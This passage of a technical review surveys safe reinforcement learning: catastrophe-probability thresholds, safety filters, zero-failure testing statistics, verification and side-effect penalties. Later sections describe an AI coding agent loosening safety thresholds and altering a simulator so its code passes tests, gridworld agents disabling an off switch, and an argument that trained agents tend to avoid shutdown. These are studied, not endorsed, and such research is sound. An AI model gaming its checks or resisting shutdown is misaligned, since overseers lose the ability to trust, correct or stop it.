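A policy that meets the threshold has at most a 1 − p probability of catastrophe before arrival, even counting catastrophic states that the agent could have left. In the lava gridworld, p = 0.9 allows the short route, p = 0.95 rules it out, and no policy can meet p = 0.995. Like Otsubo's rule, the threshold can also reject a safer policy for stalling too often.

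Computing the exact probability is usually impractical, so Pan and colleagues derive a lower bound. They give target states a value of −M and unsafe states a value of M, where M is a positive constant. Every other state x has the value

$$V(x) = \min\{g(x),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\},$$

where x′ is the next state and g is a positive function that can vary with the state, which gives the agent some feedback before its first success. Whenever V(x) is negative, the probability of success from x is at least −V(x)/M.

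Discounting can put this bound well below the true probability of safe arrival. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to arrive safely after 100 steps gets a bound of only 0.37. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing it by the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs, where T is the arrival time. Their algorithm, RAPCPO, uses the corrected figure in training, but they don't treat it as a certified bound, so setting p = 0.95 doesn't guarantee that the trained agent succeeds 95% of the time.

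The main RAPCPO experiments used p = 0.5, which would allow half of all runs to fail, but the agents did better than that. RAPCPO had a reach rate of 78.5% in a robot navigation task and 88.7% in an aircraft task, compared with 62.3% and 74.0% for RC-PPO, an earlier method, after the same amount of training. A one-legged hopping robot had a reach rate of 94.3% with noise added to its actions. Reach rates don't distinguish runs that ended in an unsafe state from runs that ran out of time.

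The hopping robot also shows the effect of the threshold p. At p = 0, the robot saved energy by hardly moving and seldom reached its target. Values between 0.1 and 0.7 gave high reach rates with moderate energy use. Between 0.8 and 1, energy use rose sharply and the reach rate barely improved.

Most constrained methods limit the expected cost of unsafe behaviour instead, which can permit rare catastrophes. Suppose that scraping a wall has a cost of 1, a fatal crash has a cost of 1,000, and the limit is 1 per run. A robot that scrapes one wall in every run meets the limit, but so does a robot that never scrapes a wall and has a fatal crash once in 1,000 runs. A limit on the long-run average cost per step is even weaker, because one crash adds nothing to the average over an endless run. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled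 Control*, object that expected costs spread the danger at one state over a whole journey, while a collision takes only a single step. A probability threshold also permits catastrophes, but it sets an explicit limit on how likely they can be.

### Filtering every action

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) aims for a failure probability of exactly 0 in both training and use. It uses a safety filter, which checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe.

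Let Ω be the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy is certain to avoid failure even when the environment is random. An action taken in Ω is safe if every state it could lead to is also in Ω. A perfect filter leaves safe actions alone and replaces every other action with a safe one.

Their theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every training run starts in Ω, that the environment's rules don't change, and that rewards are bounded. Under these conditions, the agent never leaves Ω, however badly it has learned so far. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems also converges with the filter in place, provided it still explores enough. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

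The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Every action the agent proposes has the effect of some safe action, and every safe action remains available. The best return with the filter is therefore the best return among safe policies, and the agent can learn to achieve it without knowing that the filter is there. The filter has to stay in place after training, because the agent may steer straight at a wall if the filter always turned it away during training.

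The theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, which may be useless. In the lava gridworld, slips can carry the robot down the middle column into the lava, so none of that column is in Ω. A perfect filter therefore keeps the robot in the left column forever, and its probability of reaching the goal is 0. The theorem still holds, because every other policy that is certain to avoid the lava from the start also has a 0 probability of reaching the goal. The long route would have reached the goal 99% of the time, with a 1% risk of ending in the lava. If the floor didn't slope, the filter would block only the fatal move and wouldn't reduce the robot's chance of reaching the goal.

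Some environments have no safe states. In Chatterjee and colleagues' example of a number with normally distributed noise, a large enough shock could push the system out of its safe range from any state, so Ω is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. Oh and colleagues have in mind systems whose disturbances have a known limit. This is reasonable for many machines, but the guarantee holds only if the disturbances stay within that limit.

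A perfect filter is also hard to build. Oh and colleagues note that exact methods don't scale beyond about six continuous state dimensions, while the observations in their two tests have 40 and 72. They therefore trained a fallback policy to keep a simulated car out of danger, and used it in two kinds of filter. One uses a learned estimate of whether the car is still safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action if the car can stop without a violation. This test works because a stationary car stays safe in these tasks. A filter for an aircraft would need a different state known to be safe, and any simulated check needs an accurate simulator.

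An agent that looks for danger only a few steps ahead can still fail often. In a Pacman test in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent failed in about a quarter of episodes whether its risk horizon was two steps (77 of 311) or three (68 of 275).

Oh and colleagues tested their filters in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. They compared the filtered agents with CPO, which limits expected cost, and with the standard algorithm SAC. The SAC agent received no penalty for a violation, but a violation ended the episode, so the agent lost all later rewards. In the Goal task, this setup is close to training on the goal alone, although the agent also earned reward for getting nearer to the goal.

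With the simulation-based filter, the car had no violations in either task over five training runs. With the learned estimate, it had some, but fewer than with SAC or CPO. The filtered agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of both baselines, and on the Circle task the simulation-based filter also sped up learning.

SAC's total violations levelled off as training went on, so the goal-seeking agent learned to avoid the walls and pillars, but only after hitting them. On the Goal task it had fewer violations than CPO, even though CPO had an explicit limit on them. This is encouraging for goal-directed training, but CPO learned much more slowly and was still performing poorly during the first 100,000 steps, the period the count covered. On the Circle task, which has no destination, SAC had the most violations of any method.

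According to the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the filters' fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the agent in the Goal task. The violation counts cover only the agent's training. Like Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' safety policy, the method moves the dangerous part of learning into a simulator. One filter can then protect any number of agents with different goals, as long as the environment and the list of failures stay the same.

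### A separate emergency controller

Lin and colleagues divide the work between two controllers that learn at the same time. A regular controller tries to keep the average cost of the task low. An emergency controller tries to keep the system in its safe states, and learns faster. If H is the time of the first unsafe state, the emergency controller maximises

$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\log P(H > n),$$

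which measures how quickly the chance of having stayed safe shrinks. With a 1% risk on every step, that chance is $0.99^n$ and λ is about −0.01. If the system never fails, λ is 0. The emergency controller assumes that the regular controller will take the worst possible action, so its protection doesn't depend on the regular controller behaving sensibly. The regular controller then learns as if the system were certain to stay safe.

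Lin and colleagues prove that if some emergency policy can always prevent failure, the emergency controller's learned values converge to values that select such a policy. The guarantee applies to the converged policy when it acts without exploring, but not to behavior during training or to a policy from training that stopped before convergence.

The first test of the method, Q-SCC, used a 5×5 grid where three hazard cells form a barrier between the start and the goal, with a gap at each end. The regular controller picks a direction, and the emergency controller picks one of two modes. In Normal mode, the robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and may slip into a hazard. In Shield mode, this probability is 0.6, and the robot stays where it is whenever it would have entered a hazard. The second test used a simplified version of CarGoal, a Safety Gymnasium task in which a car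 has to get around a line of hazards.

The comparison methods were RCRL and RESPO, which learn to predict future violations and weigh safety against reward. Q-SCC, RCRL and RESPO could all use Shield mode. Each method trained from 100 random seeds, and the final policies ran for up to 60 decisions during evaluation. In both environments, Q-SCC had a violation probability of exactly 0 and a substantial probability of reaching the goal. RCRL and RESPO were less likely to reach the goal and had high violation probabilities.

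Q-SCC had no violations, but Shield mode prevents every violation by construction, so a fixed rule of always choosing Shield would also have had none. In Normal mode, a robot passing through a gap in the grid has about a 12% chance of slipping into the hazard beside it. The experiment therefore shows that Q-SCC learned when to use an existing protection, and that the other two methods often failed to. The experiment did not include an agent trained on the goal alone. RESPO did better in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where it had the best performance of the safe methods on the full CarGoal task, with an acceptable level of violations.

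Lin and colleagues note that their theory does not cover their CarGoal test. Their proof assumes that, whatever the controllers do, the system can get from any safe state to any other without leaving the safe set. This holds in the grid but not in the CarGoal model. The assumption matters because λ measures only recurring risks. If a car had a 50% chance of crashing as it passed a barrier and no chance of crashing afterwards, P(H > n) would settle at 0.5 and λ would be 0, the same as for a car that never crashed.

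## Measuring whether the probability of catastrophe has fallen

Most experiments with goal-seeking agents report a success rate, which is weak evidence about catastrophe. Even when a successful run can't contain a catastrophe, a success rate of 99% is consistent with any catastrophe rate from 0 to 1%. The catastrophe rate can also rise while the success rate is rising.

To measure whether the probability of catastrophe has fallen, researchers have to sort the runs that missed the goal into harmless and catastrophic ones, and decide how to count a robot that is still falling over when time runs out.

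Total reward is also a poor substitute for measuring the probability of catastrophe. In a simulated hopping task in *CAPSULE* (2026), the baseline TRPO-Lag broke the safety constraints more often than any other method and earned more reward as a result.

### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose that runs are independent and each has the same probability p of catastrophe. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

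$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a catastrophe | 95% upper limit on the risk per run |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% |

The same formula appears in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which gives the figure of 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Medical researchers use a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the limit at about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it, and also advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed its patients. Both questions apply to agents, since a simulator may not register collisions, and a test that ends when a robot arrives will miss a fall a moment later.

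A test record with no catastrophes is also weak evidence that a new policy is safer than an old one. A policy with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per run completes 300 runs without one 74% of the time. An experimenter needs about 47,000 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 0.1% to 0.05% at the usual 5% significance level.

Learning algorithms can be overconfident in the same way if they estimate their uncertainty from how much their samples vary. An action that is occasionally disastrous can produce the same sample as one that is always safe, with no variation in the results. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that an algorithm of this kind needs an extra margin for error even when its samples don't vary.

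The formula also assumes that nobody chose the policy because it passed the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that developers have already tuned a system to pass. If a developer tests 20 policies for 300 runs each, and each policy has a 1% risk of catastrophe per run, there is a 63% chance that at least one finishes without a catastrophe. The developer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new runs.

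Testing one trained agent many times also provides little evidence about the training method, which may produce a worse agent next time. Li and colleagues trained five agents per method and averaged three measures (time at goal, survival time and goal coverage) over 128 parallel environments. Even 128 runs without a failure would only have put an upper bound of 2.3% on an agent's failure rate.

Risk accumulates over repeated runs just as it does over steps, so a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per run becomes a 63% risk of at least one catastrophe over 1,000 runs. To be 95% confident that this risk is at most 1% over 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 298,000 runs without a catastrophe, or roughly 300 for each run in use. That many runs are often possible in a simulator but rarely with a physical robot.

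### When the conditions change

An upper limit from test runs, like the bound on catastrophe, applies only to the starting states and environment of the test. In the lava gridworld, the probability of catastrophe on the long route rises from 0.01 to 0.1 if the robot starts in the cell above the lava. From the usual start, it rises to 0.04 if the floor becomes steeper and the slip probability doubles to 0.2, and tests on a level floor would have shown no risk.

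*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe-learning algorithms that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met the safety limits on the training patients often broke them on new patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin. A filter that predicted each patient's blood sugar and discouraged risky recommendations increased the time patients spent in the safe range by 13% to 14% for the stronger algorithms.

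Success rates can also fall sharply in a new environment. In *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026), a simulated four-legged robot reached a 90% success rate in training but only 61.4% in a very different environment. If every collision ends the run, the catastrophe rate could be as high as 10% in training and 38.6% in the new environment.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability of entering an unsafe state after the environment changes by the old probability plus a term proportional to the size of the change. For rare catastrophes, the added term can easily exceed the old probability. If the old risk was 0.01% and the change adds 1%, the bound rises to 1.01%, about 100 times the old risk. The bound also requires the environment's behaviour to vary smoothly with the change, which rules out cases such as a new wall across the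 agent's path. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this kind of case by placing obstacles on the best route from training, and treats even one altered grid cell as a major shift.

### Testing from many states

An agent's performance can also vary widely within one environment. Racetrack, a standard test, is a grid where a car has to get from a starting line to a goal line without hitting a wall. The agent controls the car's acceleration, but with a probability of 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the map, the acceleration fails and the speed stays the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −20 for hitting a wall.

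On one map, standard deep Q-learning reached the goal from its start cells with a probability of only 0.5. It had begun every training run there and had seen too little of the rest of the track. Go-Explore, an earlier method that restarts runs from rarely visited states, had a goal probability of 0.65. The researchers' own method, RARE, had one of 0.74. RARE works as follows:

1. During training, the agent stores states that are new to it or whose values it seems to have estimated badly.
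2. Every 10,000 runs, it narrows these down to between 127 and 292 states, depending on the map, and simulates the current policy from each to estimate its goal probability.
3. It compares each estimate with the best result so far from similar states. The difference is the estimated regret.
4. It then starts more training runs from states with high regret, or replays more of the experience that began there.

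Using regret prevents the agent from spending too much time on states where even the best policy would often fail. On a map with a narrow alley of such states, a version based only on low goal probabilities trained there too much and did worse overall.

The study doesn't show whether crashes became rarer, because it doesn't count them separately from runs that timed out. The goal probabilities of 0.74 for RARE and 0.5 for deep Q-learning mean only that at most 26% of RARE's runs and at most 50% of deep Q-learning's runs crashed. RARE is certain to be safer only if deep Q-learning crashed in more than 26% of runs. The averages also leave out agents that never found the goal. Each estimate is accurate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, which is enough to compare 0.5 with 0.74 but could easily miss a crash risk of 0.1%. RARE also chooses to train where the agent performs badly, so it may crash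 more often during training.

Restarting can reduce the number of runs needed to measure rare risks. Gros and colleagues compare their restarts to importance splitting, a technique that estimates the probability of each stage on the way to a disaster and multiplies the results. Suppose a one-in-a-million disaster has six stages, each with a 10% chance of leading to the next. Using 300 runs per stage, or 1,800 in total, gives about the same precision as more than 5 million ordinary runs. But the tester has to know the stages in advance, and the estimate leaves out any other route to disaster.

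### Verifying a learned controller

Formal verification covers every possibility within a mathematical model, whereas test runs only sample what might happen. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, an early verification method for controllers that use neural networks. MOSAIC gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. The user has to supply the probabilities of faults and a model of how each action changes the state. In the experiments, the system had a 0.2 probability of carrying out an action twice, which was the fault being modeled.

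MOSAIC divides the starting states into boxes, each covering a range of values for every variable, such as a pole's angle and speed. It splits each box until it can determine which action the network chooses throughout each piece. It then calculates a new box that contains every state the action could lead to, and repeats this for the next step. It counts a whole box as a failure if any state in it is one, so the final upper bound on the risk can be too high but never too low. Splitting the starting boxes more finely can bring the bound closer to the true risk.

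For a controller that balanced a pendulum, the upper bound on the risk was exactly 0 for some groups of starting states, which no number of test runs without a failure could establish. However, the bound covered only seven steps, while training runs lasted up to 1,000. If the bound were 0.1% for every seven steps, the risk over 1,000 steps could be as high as 13%. The calculation also took roughly 50 minutes, and the model grew to about 225,000 abstract states, even though the pendulum has only two variables.

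Verifying a policy over long periods is still difficult. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that the most mature tools check one decision at a time, such as whether sensor noise could make a robot drive into an obstacle ahead. A policy can pass this check at every step and still fail as small errors build up. The survey lists long horizons, rare events and inaccurate models of the environment as open problems.

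Some newer methods are faster but have a small chance of error. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found violation rates below 1% for a navigation policy with memory on a 16-by-16 grid. An exact method did not finish the same problem within 45 minutes.

### Estimating how safety decays

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, address long periods by estimating how quickly the chance of having stayed safe shrinks. Let T be the time of the first failure under a fixed policy. After enough steps,

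$$P(T > t \mid s_0 = s) \approx c\,\varphi(s)\,\beta^t,$$

where c is a constant. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures the safety of the whole policy, and its logarithm is the λ that Lin and colleagues' emergency controller maximises. With β = 0.9999, the chance of having stayed safe falls by about 10% every 1,000 steps. The function φ(s) measures how safe one starting state is relative to others. If one state has half the φ of another, an agent that starts there has half the chance of still being safe much later. (Mathematically, β and φ are the largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenfunction of the operator that advances the survival probability by one step.)

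A neural network learns a version of φ that scores each state and action, from recorded steps and without a model of the environment. Training makes the average score after a step equal to β times the score before it, with a score of 0 after a failure. The method learns β at the same time. It uses no discount factor, so a late failure doesn't count for less than an early one.

Agents in four simulated tasks balanced reward and survival better when they maximised reward while keeping β above a target close to 1 than when they used any of three other methods, including one with no safety constraint. One task, a difficult lunar landing, rewarded agents only for reaching the goal. Each method had at most 60 runs per task, and even 60 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 4.9%.

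Jang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to pour almonds into a pan. A policy trained to imitate human demonstrations proposed 50 actions at a time, and the robot used the learned scores to choose among them. In one recorded run without this selection, the score dropped when the robot had a poor grip on the bowl, before any almonds spilled. Choosing the action with the tenth-highest score worked best, because the highest-scoring action was more likely to be unlike anything in the training data. Each setting had only 20 trials, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 13.9%.

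Jang and colleagues note that the method can overestimate safety early in training. It also needs examples of failure, and may not distinguish safe states from states missing from its data. Like λ, β does not reflect risks that the agent faces only once. If the robot in the lava gridworld stays at the goal, β is 1 for both routes, and only φ differs between them. At the start of the short route, φ is 0.90 of its value at the goal, compared with 0.99 at the start of the long route. EigenSafe's theory excludes such cases by assuming that every safe state can be reached from every other, and Lin and colleagues make a similar assumption.

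### What a fair test has to count

A fair test separately counts, for training and for use, the runs that reach the goal, end in catastrophe, do both or do neither. It compares the agent with a specified policy under the same conditions, including time after reaching the goal, and uses several independently trained agents for each training method.

The invented results below compare a goal-trained agent with a penalty-trained one.

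| Training reward | Period | Goal | Catastrophe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | Training | 31,000 | 9,200 | 9,800 |
| Goal and penalty | Training | 30,000 | 4,100 | 15,900 |
| Goal only | Use | 9,890 | 6 | 104 |
| Goal and penalty | Use | 9,700 | 3 | 297 |

The goal-trained agent had more than twice as many catastrophes as the other agent during training. In use it had 6 and the other agent had 3, which is very weak evidence of a real difference. If the two agents were equally dangerous and their runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. A split of 12 to 3 would be much stronger evidence, because under the same assumptions a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time.

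## Catastrophes that do not stop the agent from reaching its goal

An agent that seeks only its goal has a reason to avoid lava that would stop it from reaching the goal, but no reason to avoid harming others if it can still reach the goal afterward. If the harm makes the goal easier to reach, an agent that is better at pursuing its goal is more likely to cause that harm.

Adding a keypad to the gridworld's start cell shows this reversal. Entering the correct six-digit code opens a valve that drains the lava into an occupied house next door, leaving ordinary floor. The robot can then reach the goal by moving right twice. Each key press takes one step, and slips on this route only delay the robot.

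| Policy | Reaches the goal | Enters the lava | Floods the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves and key presses | 0.09 | 0.91 | Almost 0 |
| Long route | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Drains the lava | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If flooding the house raises the probability of reaching the goal by one percentage point, an agent that maximises that probability will flood the house every time. The bound on catastrophe still holds for lava, which stops the agent from reaching the goal, but it doesn't cover flooding the house, because the agent can still reach the goal afterwards.

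A higher discount factor and a penalty for entering the lava, which both made the robot more careful about lava, can now lead it to flood the house by draining the lava. Draining takes at least eight steps, so an agent that discounts future reward more heavily prefers the long route. With γ = 0.99, the long route is worth 0.936 and draining 0.924. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.984 and 0.992, so the agent drains the lava. At γ = 0.99, any lava penalty above about 1.27 also makes the agent drain the lava instead of walking round it.

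A penalty for flooding the house would solve the problem, and if rewards are not discounted, the penalty would only have to exceed 0.01. But to add this penalty, the designer would have to foresee that the agent might flood the house.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable agent could cause too many different harms for a designer to rule out each one after noticing it. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores the outcome and not the actions that led to it. A reward for reaching a goal is a simple example, but training an agent to imitate people's actions doesn't use a consequentialist objective.

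One example is a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. Its objective is to minimize power outages and write code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

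In the formal model, the designer's true preferences are a reward function r* that gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. Because r* is too complex to write down, the designer gives the agent a proxy, r̂, fixed in advance. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

A catastrophe is an expected true reward below a threshold, V†, which lies between two reference values. The upper value is the best that a policy can do when it is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences, like the untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower value, $\bar V$, is the true reward that a fully informed agent achieves when it maximises a reward function unrelated to those preferences. The true reward in that case has a standard deviation of $\bar\sigma$, and V† must be at least $\bar V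 + \bar\sigma/2$.

The main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must carry about the true preferences if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{att}(o)}\; d_{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the minimum number of bits the designer has to supply, whether as code, written principles or examples of human choices. The expected attainability $p_{att}(o)$ is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring about outcome o if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The last factor measures how far the required performance is from what an unrelated objective would give.

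A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe and that each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable. This is like sorting the outcomes at random into 1,000 boxes, when the agent will be able to open only one and the designer doesn't know which. The agent opens its box and takes the outcome with the highest proxy reward. A safe choice is therefore likely only if the proxy ranks a safe outcome first in most of the boxes. The proxy must contain separate information about each box, because in this model knowing that one outcome is safe gives no information about any other.

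For a 50% chance of a safe outcome, the formula gives about 2.3 bits per box, or 2,300 bits in total. For a 99% chance, the total is about 6,500 bits. A goal that picks out one state among a billion carries only about 30 bits, so in such an environment no goal of this kind could give a fully informed agent even a 50% chance of a safe outcome.

The total depends much more on how rare attainable outcomes are than on how rare safe ones are. If safe outcomes were a million times rarer, the 2.3 bits per box would rise only to about 12, whereas the same change in attainable outcomes would make the total a million times larger. Marklund and colleagues suggest that in the coding example, describing one outcome could take terabytes, and a designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes to be sure that at least one is attainable. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured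 either quantity for a real system.

The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. In practice, a rule such as "keep the house dry" covers a huge number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that have the same value. They argue that grouping would help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, so a whole group would be about as hard to attain as one of its members.

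But some groups of safe outcomes are easy to attain. In the gridworld with the keypad, a robot can reach the goal and keep the house dry with probability 0.99, so the attainability factor is about 1 and a few bits are enough for a safe objective. The argument is much stronger for an agent that runs a power grid than for one that crosses a room. For agents between these two, its strength depends on whether the designer can describe a broad group of safe outcomes that the agent can nearly always attain.

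### Limiting what the agent can do

In the table above, the least and most capable robots are the dangerous ones. The random robot usually ends up in the lava, and the robot that knows the code floods the house. A robot that can plan a route but doesn't know the code causes either kind of harm only 1% of the time.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start by choosing at random among the policies that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the environment. They then shift the probabilities towards policies with higher expected proxy reward, and a number λ sets the strength of the shift. If one of these policies has an expected proxy reward 1 point higher than another, it is about 11% more likely to be chosen when λ = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely when λ = 10.

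According to the theorem, however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy and some λ above 0 give a better result than using no information, provided only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. So even a crude objective can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. But the theorem doesn't give a way to find the right λ, and the improvement may be tiny.

Developers already apply rough versions of this limit by keeping a trained model close to the model it started from or by stopping training early. Both also limit how useful the agent can become. Marklund and colleagues see more promise in letting the agent keep learning what people want while it acts. Their model leaves this out because its proxy never changes. They also leave open whether the theorem applies to a system that stops learning once it is in use, since such a system is not explicitly maximising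 anything.

### Telling a catastrophe from a broken vase

A robot that knocks over a vase causes harm, but hardly a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a scale for distinguishing the two. They also replace the lower reference value described above, which they had used in an early version of the other paper. They now consider it problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve in a particular environment.

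The new scale has two fixed points. The baseline value $V^\emptyset$ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^\perp$ is the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences. To make this precise, the paper takes the probability distribution over sequences that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

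$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

When the baseline is the higher of the two, η is roughly the share of existing benefits that the agent destroys.

The paper's worked example is a 48-by-48 grid with one cell people want to be near and another they want to avoid. People have already moved the state close to the good cell and will keep improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that brings the value down to 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

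The grid is too abstract for anyone to care about what happens in it, so the paper also considers Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city. Two of the simplest distributions to describe are a world of random blocks and a world of only air. Neither contains a city, and a program short enough to describe only such simple worlds could hardly describe one. The orthogonal value is therefore the value of a world without the city. This is still well above the worst possible value, which a designer with a phobia of spiders might assign to a city where every building looks like a spider.

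The paper rejects random actions as a reference point. A player acting randomly in Minecraft changes almost nothing, so its result is close to the baseline, but in another environment random actions could destroy everything. Both problems occur in the gridworld, where a robot acting randomly usually destroys itself but almost never floods the house.

This scale measures an average, which limits its use for estimating the probability of catastrophe. Suppose an agent in the 48-by-48 grid achieves 9 in 95% of runs and destroys everything in the other 5%. Its average is 8.55, which is above the baseline, so its performance isn't catastrophic for any η. Someone who wants to limit the chance of a disaster would still have to count the bad runs separately.

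### Penalising the loss of options

Another approach is to penalise side effects in general, so that nobody has to list them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a penalty that reduces the agent's reward when its actions leave fewer states within reach. Unlike a fixed rule against irreversible actions, the penalty lets the agent break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is large enough, but a small saving in time doesn't justify breaking a vase.

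At each step, the method compares the agent's state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, which represents how things would otherwise have been. The penalty is a constant β times the relative reachability measure

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\{R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\}.$$

Here |S| is the number of states and R(x; y) is how easily an agent in state x can reach state y. Without discounting, this is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y. The measure is therefore the average loss of reachability over all states.

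In the gridworld with the keypad, the designer does not have to mention flooding, but the description of the state must include whether the house is dry. Flooding the house makes every state with a dry house unreachable. These are about half of all states, so the measure is about 0.5. Even if the agent incurs the penalty only once, the penalty outweighs the 0.01 gained by draining the lava for any β above about 0.02.

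The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small gridworlds:

- the state in which the agent started
- the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start
- the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing on its last step only (the stepwise baseline).

In the Sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Eating the sushi makes the starting state unreachable, so an agent that uses the starting state as its baseline takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

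In the Vase test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of a belt and break. An agent with the second baseline engages in offsetting. It rescues the vase, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks after all.

In the Box test, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal, and taking the shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner. The table gives scores for the discounted version of the penalty, with 1 for the best possible behaviour and 0 for the unsafe behaviour.

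| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Nothing since the start | Nothing on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | High | High | High |

In two of the three tests, the wrong baseline made the agent do worse than it did with no penalty. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, failed the Box test with every baseline. It gives every irreversible push the maximum penalty, so the agent has no incentive to choose a push that it can partly undo.

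The stepwise baseline did best, but it needs a sensible definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilt the coffee anyway.

These tests also gave the method help it wouldn't have in practice. The agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The researchers chose β by checking which of eight values scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. The exact measure compares every pair of states, which is impossible in anything much larger than a gridworld.

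### Why avoiding shutdown resembles avoiding lava

Being switched off stops a goal-directed agent from reaching its goal, just as falling into the lava does. If an operator stops the gridworld robot in 5% of runs, its goal probability on the long route falls from 0.99 to about 0.94. An agent that maximises goal probability will therefore disable the off switch if it can do so without lowering that probability in some other way. Its reward is the same whether an accident stops it or an operator switches it off after noticing the water in the house next door.

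Krakovna and colleagues saw a version of this in another gridworld, where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before the agent reached its goal. With the second baseline, penalties for lost options did not stop the agent from disabling the switch, probably because an agent that stays on has more options than one that is switched off. Penalties for any change in options, including gains, did stop it, but they also discourage the agent from making useful changes.

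*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) asks whether training would remove this tendency. It assumes that the agent learns a reward function as its goal, and that this can be any reward function that fits its behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

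The trained agent then arrives in a new situation. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to states that it never saw in training. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any goal under which the agent prefers to shut down. The shutdown state must have a high reward.
2. Swap that reward with the reward of another new state that the agent could return to again and again.
3. The agent would collect the high reward only once by shutting down, but it can collect it many times in the other state. Under the new goal, it avoids shutdown.
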